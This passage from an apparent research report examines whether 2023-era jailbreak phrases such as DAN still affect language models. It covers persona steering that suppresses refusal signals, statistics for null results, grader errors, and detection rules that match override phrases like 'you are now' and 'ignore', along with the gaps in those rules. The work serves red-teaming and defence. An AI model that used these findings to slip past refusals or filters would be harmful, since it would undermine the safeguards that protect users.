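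The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A DAN result from one Llama model therefore probably predicts the result on a closely related Llama better than on Gemma. It is much less informative about a closed model, because outsiders can't measure how similar the two models are.

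### How assigned personas move a model

A persona assertion is meant to replace the usual assistant with another character, and researchers can now partly see whether this happens inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's internal activity over its replies in each role, then looked for the main way the roles differed. In all three models, this difference ran from roles like the ordinary assistant, such as evaluator or reviewer, to fantastical ones, such as bard or leviathan. The default assistant was almost at one end.

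Movement away from that end predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour, though some distant personas stayed harmless. One could place DAN on the same scale, but the measurements are taken from replies, after the model has begun to write. Lu and colleagues also discarded replies in which the model didn't take on its role, so their results describe models that are playing a character, and a current model may decline to be DAN.

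*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe whose scores normally separate harmful requests from benign ones. In Gemma 3 27B, assigning a persona could make that separation collapse by the end of the user's message, before the model starts its answer.

Internal measurements of refusal need careful interpretation because they may not match what the model writes. Zhong and Li imposed a compliant persona directly on two open models' internal activity, without any jailbreak text. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 69.0% to 31.9%. In Llama, the persona and refusal directions were about 100 degrees apart, which is closer to unrelated (90) than to opposite (180). Further tests indicated that the models still computed the refusal but did not express it in the reply.

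If a DAN text works in the same way, a reading from the middle layers could show a strong refusal signal just before the model complies. Fewer refusals didn't always mean more help. Llama complied with 42.2% of the harmful requests, and Zhong and Li classed another 56.2% of its replies as degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text.

Studies of visible behaviour suggest that a persona can make a model refuse some requests less often and others more often. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than usual both to follow harmful requests and to refuse benign ones, much like the invented example above. The effect can also depend on the model. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports that personas consistently reduced refusals in Qwen but increased them or had mixed effects in other models.

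### When the reading and the reply disagree

Suppose an old phrase lowers the log-odds of refusing by 3 but leaves every reply unchanged. A tester who saw only the replies would correctly report no change for those requests and settings, but wouldn't know that the phrase had moved the model closer to changing its answer. A longer conversation or further fine-tuning might then be enough to change it.

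The shift might also have no practical importance. Any several hundred extra tokens will change a model's internal activity, so the tester needs to subtract the shift that the control text produces before interpreting the result. The tester also needs to know how large a shift has to be before replies change. Borderline-safe requests could be used to measure this, since models answer some and refuse others. If the refusal rate on those requests barely changes when the log-odds move by 3, a similar move on harmful requests probably isn't very concerning. Decisions about what users will experience should give more weight to the replies than to the shift.

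Even a correct reading of the first word does not show whether the rest of the reply will refuse. Some of the 2023 jailbreak texts call for two replies, and the second may comply after the first refuses.

Refusal is harder to measure in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their first word belongs to the reasoning, and whether they will refuse may not be settled until many sentences later. A tester can read the probabilities where the answer starts, but by then the model has written a long chain of thought that may differ from run to run. The tester would have to average over many runs, which would use up most of the computation saved by not generating full answers. Zhong and Li list reasoning models among those that may behave differently from the two they studied.

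Outsiders can't read the internal activity of closed models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, so only the developers could check whether a DAN text still changes the refusal signal. Everyone else has to rely on the models' replies, and needs enough of them to distinguish a small effect of the phrase from chance.

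## When "no difference" counts as a finding

Suppose a tester adds an old jailbreak phrase to a set of requests, and the refusal rate doesn't differ significantly from the rate with the control text. The phrase may have no effect, or the test may have been too small to detect one. This is a null result only if there is evidence that any effect of the phrase is too small to matter in practice.

A significance test can't distinguish a phrase that has no effect from one whose effect the study missed. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the phrase had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A high p-value only means that the data would be unsurprising if the phrase did nothing, and they might be equally unsurprising if it changed the refusal rate by 5 percentage points.

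*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as evidence of no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

### Choosing a margin

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. Equivalence testing checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit the tester chose beforehand, called the equivalence margin. For jailbreak phrases, the margin is the largest phrase effect the tester would still treat as no practical difference.

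The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of phrase effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the margin is 3 points, the whole interval has to lie between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because the procedure combines two tests, one against effects above the upper limit and one against effects below the lower limit, each with a 5% error rate (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, 2026). Some guides are stricter; *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), for example, asks for a 95% interval.

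Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing the margin by asking what result would change someone's decision. For refusals, that depends on the starting rate. A 3-point change may be negligible on borderline-safe requests that a model refuses half the time. On harmful requests that it refuses 99% of the time, a 3-point fall would quadruple the share it answers, from 1% to 4%. A test on harmful requests therefore needs a much smaller margin.

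A margin chosen after the results are known is easy to fit to them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' internal activity, used a margin of 7 points. All five comparisons passed, but the study labels the analysis exploratory because a reviewer suggested the margin after the main results were known. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin its data would support, so readers can compare it with the margin they think appropriate.

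### A worked example

In this invented test, the tester sends each request once with the control text and once with the old phrase. Requests that the model refuses both times, or answers both times, contribute nothing to the phrase effect. The effect depends on the requests that change:

| | 400 requests | 40 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with control, refused with phrase | 12 | 2 |
| Refused with control, answered with phrase | 10 | 1 |
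| Phrase effect | +0.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 90% interval | −1.4 to +2.4 | −4.6 to +9.6 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.68 | 0.63 |

If *a* requests change to refusal and *b* change to compliance, out of *n*, then

standard error = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*,

and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the effect. For the larger test, the standard error is √(22 − 0.01) ÷ 400, or 1.17 points, so the interval extends 1.9 points each way.

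The p-values are almost the same, so a tester who looked only at them would report "no significant difference" both times. But the larger test is a null result at a 3-point margin, though not at a 2-point margin, because the phrase could still be raising the refusal rate by up to 2.4 points. The smaller test is inconclusive, because the phrase could be raising the refusal rate by almost 10 points or lowering it by almost 5.

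Someone who worries only about compliance needs to rule out only a fall in refusals. The lower end of the larger test's interval is −1.4, so the data rule out a 2-point fall, though not a 2-point rise. Statisticians call this one-sided check a non-inferiority test. The tester has to choose it before seeing the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose whichever side passed.

An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) gave language models puzzles in English and Korean and used a margin of 10 points. In follow-up tests on matched puzzles, four of the 12 models did detectably better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and all 12 models met the margin.

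The formula above is an approximation that works badly with small counts. If none of the 40 requests had changed, it would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, which would fall within any margin. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The interval for the 40-request test is therefore only a rough guide, and a real report should use an exact method.

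*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five tests for differences in paired yes-or-no data. The traditional exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The paper recommends either a slightly modified version, the mid-p test, or a more complex exact test. The p-values in the table come from the mid-p test. All of these are tests for a difference, so a tester who wants to claim equivalence still needs an interval suited to small counts.

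### How many requests a test needs

The required number depends on the margin and on how often individual requests change. If the phrase truly has no effect on the overall rate, a test will meet its margin about 80% of the time when

number of requests = 8.56 × share of requests that change ÷ margin².

In the larger example, 22 of 400 requests changed, or 5.5%. With that share, the formula gives:

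| Margin | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 190 |
| 3 points | about 520 |
| 2 points | about 1,180 |
| 1 point | about 4,710 |

The test with 400 requests met the 3-point margin, but even with no true effect, it had only about a 64% chance of doing so. If the true effect is not zero, a test needs more requests, and the number rises steeply as the effect approaches the margin.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar formula, with 6.18 in place of 8.56, and describes it as giving an 80% chance of success. The actual chance is about 60%, because the interval can cross the margin on either side and 6.18 accounts for only one side. The published requirements should therefore be about 39% higher.

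Singh's main finding doesn't depend on that formula. He analysed 1,707 published comparisons between language models and versions compressed to make them cheaper to run. In about 71% of the comparisons, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Most of the public evidence that compression does no harm is inconclusive in the same way as the 40-request test.

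Small sets of harmful requests have the same weakness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used 35 of them to compare models before and after further training. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving that threshold would take four times as many requests.

### When no refusals occur

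Even if a model answers all 300 sums inside an old wrapper, its true refusal rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for 300 sums.

The 3 comes from the probability of seeing no events in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true rate is *p*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.996 ÷ *n*. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30.

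By the same rule, a small test can establish little even when it finds no changes. If adding the phrase changes the outcome for none of 40 requests, it might still do so for up to 7.5% of similar requests. Lowering that limit to 3% takes 100 requests with no changes, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that a count of zero is only as reliable as the method used to detect the event. A grader that can't recognise refusals written in the voice of DAN will count none of them, however many there are.

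### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect can let a phrase pass one side of an equivalence test automatically. If a model refuses 0.5% of ordinary questions with the control text, no phrase can reduce that rate by more than half a point, so any phrase would meet a 2-point margin for increased compliance. A ceiling effect, in which a rate is too close to 100% to rise much, can let a phrase pass the other side automatically.

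Intervals are also narrowest near 0% and 100%, so a test with results in that range can look especially precise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one model gave the desired answer to about 95% of a set of questions about self-interest, and the smallest detectable change was about 3 points. For another model, which gave the desired answer about 63% of the time, it was about 8 to 11 points. The test was more precise for the first model mainly because that model's answers hardly varied.

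A tester should report the control rate next to the phrase effect. If the control rate is so close to 0% or 100% that it could not have moved by more than the margin in that direction, the tester should claim a null result only for the other direction.

### Opposite effects that cancel

An average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. Suppose a phrase makes one model refuse more and another refuse less, and the tester gives each model 400 requests:

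| | Changed to refusal | Changed to compliance | Phrase effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 6 | +6 points | +3.6 to +8.4 |
| Model B | 6 | 30 | −6 points | −8.4 to −3.6 |
| Both together | 36 | 36 | 0 points | −1.7 to +1.7 |

The combined result falls comfortably within a 2-point margin, even though the phrase clearly affects both models. Testing more requests would only narrow the misleading interval. The same could happen if a tester combined persona assertions with developer-mode claims, and one family raised refusals while the other lowered them.

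An average can also hide an effect if it includes models whose refusal rates are already at the floor and can't fall further. If a phrase lowers refusals by 6 points on one model and four others are at the floor, the average change is −1.2 points. *NOLLI* excluded models that had scored at the floor from its equivalence tests. Someone testing old phrases could leave such models out of the average and report them separately.

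Effects can also cancel within a single model. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A phrase could likewise add as many refusals on one topic as it removes on another, much as the old texts did on PaLM 2.

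Reports should therefore give the number of changes in each direction and break them down by model, phrase family and type of request. Some changes will be random, and sending the control text twice shows how many. If 22 requests change between the two control runs, the 22 changes in the worked example are no evidence that the phrase affected any of the requests.

### Repeated runs and related requests

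Asking each request several times reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions in which averaging repeated answers reduces the error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1 or 2. But repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. If forty requests were asked ten times each and the model responded to each one the same way every time, nine of the ten runs would add nothing, but a formula that counted 400 separate results would make the interval about a third as wide as it should be.

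Similar requests, such as OR-Bench's several rewrites of each harmful request, cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* used six paraphrases of most of its questions and kept each question's paraphrases together when calculating intervals. It resampled whole questions at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and based the intervals on the spread of the resulting averages. A test of jailbreak phrases can do the same by keeping each request together with everything derived from it.

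The tester also has to combine repeated runs in the same way for the phrase and the control. Many attack studies count a success if any of several attempts works. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They also sent 160 plain requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, with a lot of randomness in the replies, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A tester who ran DAN 50 times and the control once could easily mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of DAN.

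### Many comparisons and changing models

Testing three phrase families on five models with four sets of requests gives 60 comparisons. If the phrases do nothing and the tester uses the usual 5% threshold, about three will be significant by chance. A headline about one model that "still responds to DAN" may be based on one of those three.

The chance of a false claim of equivalence also grows with the number of comparisons. *PRISM* made five, so it used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones to keep the overall error rate at 5%. In the worked example with 400 requests, a 98% interval would run from −2.2 to +3.2 and would no longer meet the 3-point margin. The correction is unnecessary if the tester makes only one claim, that the phrase has no practical effect on any of the five models, and requires all five 90% intervals to meet the margin. A real effect on even one model would then usually block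 the claim.

A commercial model may also change during the test. If the tester runs all the control prompts in the first week and all the phrase prompts in the second, an unannounced update between them would look like a phrase effect, or could cancel a real one. Alternating the two kinds of prompt spreads the effect of any update across both. An unchanged model's results can also vary with the server it runs on. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, results for the same model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the margin in the example.

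### Errors in grading

A program usually decides which replies are refusals, and its mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored, can be larger than the effect under study. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers from the same replies raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Early jailbreak research had a well-known problem of this kind. Graders often counted any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success, even if it was useless to the attacker. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but the replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

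Souly and colleagues had five people score 1,361 replies to jailbreak attempts, took the median score for each, and compared it with the scores from several automatic graders. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), these were the average errors:

| Grader | Average error |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal wording | +0.484 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.161 |
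| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT with written criteria | +0.012 |

The StrongREJECT grader scores a refusal as zero and any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. Like Nikolić and colleagues, Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make answers worse. Finding no difference in refusals therefore doesn't show that there is no difference in how much harmful help a model gives.

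An inaccurate grader can also produce a false null result. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of real refusals and mislabels 10% of other replies as refusals, both with the phrase and with the control. The measured difference is then 70% of the true one (80% minus 10%), so a phrase effect of 4 points shows up as 2.8 and wrongly falls within a 3-point margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. That is true when there is no real difference, but otherwise the biases make the difference look smaller.

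Graders may also make different mistakes when the phrase is present, because a persona changes how a refusal sounds. Suppose the phrase raises the true refusal rate from 40% to 45%, but the grader recognises 90% of ordinary refusals and only 80% of those written in character. The measured rate will be 36% with or without the phrase, so the phrase will appear to have no effect. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval around that result without correcting the error.

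Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example with two models. Half of the attacks truly succeed on each model, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model and attack method. For an old phrase, that means having people label a sample of replies to prompts with the phrase and another sample from the control. Checking that the grader labels the same reply the same way twice is not enough, since it may repeat its mistakes.

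### What a report needs to state

A null result applies only to the conditions of the test, and changing a single setting can reverse it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compared an open model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful with one trained on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model trained on harmful advice gave desired answers about self-interest 1.2 points less often, a difference well within the noise, but with reasoning off the gap was 30.4 points. The study concerned training, not jailbreak phrases, but a tester who tries DAN with only one reasoning setting could miss a difference in the same way.

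For others to rely on a finding of no difference, the report should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, and whether the tester used a product, an API or the model's weights
- the system prompt, the amount of randomness, the reasoning setting and the maximum reply length
- the exact old text and every control text, including any names the tester changed
- the margin, the reason for it, and when the tester chose it
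- the number of requests, the runs per request, and the changes in each direction for every model and phrase family
- the interval for each phrase effect and the grader's error rates with and without the phrase

Few published claims of equivalence state a numerical margin in advance or release individual test results. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none did either. Individual results are especially useful for old jailbreak phrases because the test may be impossible to repeat once the provider has withdrawn the model. With the replies to each request, another researcher can still apply a narrower margin or a better grader.

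## How well phrase-matching rules detect jailbreak attempts

A phrase-matching rule flags or blocks prompts that contain listed words or phrases. It doesn't check the model's reply, so it flags a DAN text whether or not the text still affects the model. Published tests suggest that these rules are good at finding texts the rule writers already know but poor at finding other attacks. They also flag a lot of innocent writing, so most alerts can be false when real attempts are rare.

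### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest rule is a list of phrases that a program searches for in each prompt. A regular expression is a more flexible pattern that can allow several spellings or require one phrase to come somewhere after another. Both methods compare characters, not meaning.

NOVA, an open-source tool for writing rules that match prompts, supports keywords and regular expressions, along with two methods that consider meaning. Rule writers can give an example sentence and set how similar in meaning a prompt must be to match it. They can also describe in ordinary language what to look for and use a language model to check whether a prompt fits.

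A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate jailbreaks from other prompts, rather than using a written list. The simplest classifiers use word counts, with extra weight on words that are rare in the collection as a whole. Others use a small language model such as BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account.

A classifier's training labels determine what it learns to detect. Some developers label prompts by whether they have the form of an attack, and others by whether the request is harmful. A DAN prompt that only asks for "1 + 1" has the form of an attack but requests nothing harmful, so two classifiers could disagree about it even if each is accurate on its own labels.

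### Splunk's rules for Copilot

Splunk, a company that makes software for searching security logs, publishes several rules for checking prompts that employees send to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Employers run the rules on exported prompts, so the rules raise alerts after the prompts are sent and don't block them.

Splunk's rule for persona assertions, *M365 Copilot Impersonation Jailbreak Attack*, flags any prompt that contains one of eight expressions, including "act as", "you are now" and "amoral". It then sorts the matches into types, such as an unrestricted AI persona, and gives those that fit no specific type a generic role-play label. One of the eight expressions is "being", so a question about employee well-being would raise an alert. The rule also matches parts of words, so "contact as soon as possible" counts as "act as".

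Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* rule gives each matching prompt a score from 1 to 4 and flags those that score at least 2. "Pretend you are" followed by "amoral" scores 4. Any prompt containing "ignore", "bypass" or "override" scores 3, so the rule also flags a request to ignore the blank rows in a spreadsheet.

Splunk's *M365 Copilot Agentic Jailbreak Attack* is meant to detect prompts that try to give Copilot lasting instructions. According to its description, it counts the different warning signs in each user's session, but the published search does no counting and flags a prompt that contains even one sign. One sign is the word "persona", which marketing teams use for an imaginary typical customer. Another is "every" or "all" followed later by "prompt", a pattern that also matches "please call the supplier promptly" because the search finds those letters inside "call" and "promptly".

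None of these rules includes "DAN" or "developer mode". They would probably still detect many of the 2023 texts, because those texts are long and often contain wording like "act as" or "ignore".

Splunk labels all three rules experimental, says its team has not fully tested them, and supplies them switched off. The rules' pages show failing automated tests and list no detection rates.

### Detecting texts that are already known

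*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that automatically generates rules for searching logs, including rules with the keyword "DAN mode". It reports that every rule matched its test line, but each line contained the rule's own first keyword, so the test confirms that the software runs and provides no evidence about real attacks.

The rules for chatbot prompts also raised no false alarms in 700 checks on neutral prompts. Those checks probably came from applying seven rules to the same 100 prompts. If so, by the rule of three, the rules could still flag up to 3% of similar prompts. Neutral prompts are also an easy test, since few people mention DAN in ordinary requests.

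Two papers tested hand-written patterns on real attack collections of prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking and involves planting instructions in material that a model will process. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 patterns found only 14.1% of the attacks, though 99.2% of the inputs they flagged were attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), regular expressions found 128 of 200 attacks (64%) from an academic benchmark. The two rates are weak evidence of which patterns were better, because each depends on how many of the attacks tested happened to use wording the patterns covered.

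Trained classifiers do much better on the 2023 texts. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, used the Shen corpus and 78 jailbreaks from another collection. They trained each kind of classifier 30 times, each time with a different random division into training and test prompts. These are the average results for three of them:

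| Classifier | Jailbreaks missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| Word counts, decision trees (Extra Trees) | 4.2% | 96.5% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1.7% | 98.4% |

Word counts alone were enough to identify about 96% of the jailbreaks, so the vocabulary of these texts must be distinctive. However, the Shen corpus contains many versions of the same texts. A random split can put one version of a DAN text in the training set and another in the test set, so the results partly measure how well a classifier recognises slightly altered copies. This is useful for finding old phrases, but it doesn't test how well the classifier detects new attacks.

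Hawkins and colleagues tried to simulate new attacks by leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data and testing BERT on that type. BERT detected 96% of the character role-plays, 92% of the appeals to ethics and 100% of the "sudo mode" texts. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, puts developer-mode claims in the same category as sudo mode, a claim of administrator access.

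These rates are probably too optimistic. Many of the type labels came from other classifiers that were only a little over 80% accurate, so some texts of the missing type probably stayed in the training data. One text can also combine several types, and other claims of special access in the training data are similar to sudo mode. The jailbreaks also came from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment shows that a classifier can generalise among the strategies of that period, which is much easier than recognising an attack invented in 2026.

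### New attacks and plain harmful requests

A detector that recognises jailbreak texts can be almost useless against a harmful request with no jailbreak around it. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with general language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their test set, called BELLS, had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 in jailbreak form, some of them based on published ChatGPT jailbreak templates. The table shows how many harmful prompts some of the systems detected:

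| System | Inside a jailbreak | Asked plainly |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% |
| Lakera Guard (Lakera) | 77.8% | 66.5% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% |

The paper's summary table appears to have these two column headings swapped. Its results by topic show LLM Guard detecting almost no plain harmful requests, which fits the order used here.

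LLM Guard evidently responds to the form of a prompt and hardly at all to what the user wants. That may be acceptable if the model's own training deals with plain harmful requests, but a company that relied on LLM Guard alone would miss nearly all of them. Mariaccia and colleagues also found detection rates close to zero for some unfamiliar attack formats, the usual weakness of detectors that learn particular patterns.

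In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six filters against nine published attack methods, using 417 harmful requests and several target models. These methods generate or transform prompts, so the results don't measure how well the filters detect fixed 2023 texts. When TAP generated the attacks on five open models, Prompt Guard flagged 94% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. InjecGuard, a detector built for prompt injection, flagged only 21% to 30%.

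Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. But someone would have to know in advance which filter to use, or run several and accept the false alarms of each. Prompt Guard's near-perfect detection rate also means little without its false-alarm rate, which was very high in another study.

### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024) created a test set called NotInject, described in *InjecGuard*, to measure how often detectors flag harmless text because of individual words. They compared word frequencies in prompt injections and ordinary prompts to find words that were unusually common in the injections, such as "ignore". A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. The language model then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113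 containing two and 113 containing three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Every alert on these 339 sentences is a mistake. Li and Liu also tested the detectors on other harmless text and on real attacks. The table shows the share that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
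| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard flagged 97% of the attacks and 99% of the harmless sentences with trigger words in NotInject, so its alerts did almost nothing to distinguish the two. It also flagged most of the other harmless text, so trigger words can't explain all its mistakes. They probably explain more of the mistakes by ProtectAI v2, whose false-alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on the other harmless text. This comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of harmless text differ in more than their trigger words.

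*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar trade-off in two prompt-injection detectors from Deepset and ProtectAI. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of the attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 82.4%. ProtectAI's had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% but missed 92% of the injections hidden in other material.

Better training can reduce a detector's reaction to single words. Li and Liu tested an early version of InjecGuard on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false-alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. A fixed word list can't improve this way because it flags a word whether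 its use is harmless or harmful.

Newer detectors of harmful content react less to the trigger words. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on NotInject in *Safety Reconstructed*. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. Granite, the worst, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, an increase of only four sentences.

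The test was easier for the newer detectors because they detect harmful content, and a sentence about ignoring a warning contains none. The trigger words also come from prompt injections, so a detector that correctly passes harmless sentences containing "ignore" might still flag ones containing "DAN" or "developer mode". Testing this would require a new set of harmless sentences that use the vocabulary of the 2023 texts.

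### Harmless requests inside a jailbreak text

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger test by the same group as BELLS, covered 33 systems from 17 developers. It used four collections of jailbreaks, including the Shen corpus, and some harmless requests put inside jailbreak wrappers. The median false-alarm rate on these harmless requests was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general language models. Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks (95.3%) but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

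Whether those alerts were mistakes depends on the detector's purpose. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by its request, so they count an arithmetic question inside a DAN text as harmless. Under these BELLS-O labels, a rule that flagged every DAN text would have a false-alarm rate of 100% on such questions. The labels suit a company deciding which prompts to block, but a security team that wants to know who is trying out jailbreaks would count the same alerts as correct.

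A published false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers labelled harmless requests in jailbreak form. Hawkins and colleagues counted every jailbreak text as a jailbreak, regardless of the question inside it, so their results also depend on this labelling.

Newer general models tend to flag fewer harmless requests without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6% of the harmless requests and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4%, while both detected about 77% of the harmful ones. Newer models may be better at separating a request from the text around it, which phrase-matching rules don't do.

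General models' verdicts can depend heavily on the wording of their instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a language model as a detector with four versions of the instructions. With one version, the model found 11% of the injections hidden in other material and had a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. With another, it found 93% and had a false-alarm rate of 18.9%.

### Who uses the phrases innocently

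The best evidence about innocent uses comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss problems. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched one month of posts, from late May to late June, for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection, including attempts to change a model's role. After they removed text from AI review tools and from the owners of the projects, 123 posts remained. They read all of them and found that 116 were false alarms:

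- 53 were ordinary English that happened to match
- 29 reported vulnerabilities or discussed security, and quoted attacks
- 12 tested software that detects or removes injections
- 22 were something else, such as games, checklists and notices objecting to AI

Many of these people were trying to prevent attacks. GitHub has an unusual number of programmers, but phrase-matching rules can also flag innocent users elsewhere. Splunk expects its persona rule to flag novelists, game designers, teachers and researchers. A journalist who asks a chatbot to summarise an article about DAN will also paste in the name and perhaps part of the DAN prompt.

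Some people write real jailbreaks for harmless reasons. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack an Italian language model as part of a course, which produced 1,364 conversations. A detector that flagged these conversations would have correctly identified jailbreak attempts, but it would have been a mistake to treat the students as a threat.

Some phrases in the 2023 jailbreak prompts also have ordinary meanings, so rules that look for them can match harmless messages. Dan is a common first name, and a rule for "DAN" that ignores capitalization will match every email to a colleague called Dan. Developer mode is a real setting in Android phones and the Chrome browser, and people ask chatbots how to turn it on. Longer patterns avoid many of these false matches, but they still match when a researcher quotes a whole jailbreak prompt.

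### How often attempts occur

The manual check confirmed only seven of the 123 matches on GitHub (5.7%). In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, 99.2% of the matches were attacks. The patterns differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how common attacks were in the material searched. Test collections contain many attacks by design, whereas Nakibly and Babo's main survey, which looked for hidden text instead of keywords, found only 43 attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million.

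The same arithmetic applies to old jailbreak phrases. Hawkins and colleagues' BERT classifier found about 98% of the jailbreaks, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged about 1.5% of the other prompts. This is what those rates would mean for a million prompts:

| Share of prompts that are jailbreaks | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 13,500 | 88% |
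| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | about 15,000 | 6% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, someone would have to read about 16 alerts to find one jailbreak.

The true share for the 2023 phrases therefore matters a lot, and none of these detector tests measures it. The 9.3% in the Shen corpus is almost certainly far above the share in everyday conversations, because those prompts came from places where people post them. Waibl and colleagues did not test real deployment traffic.

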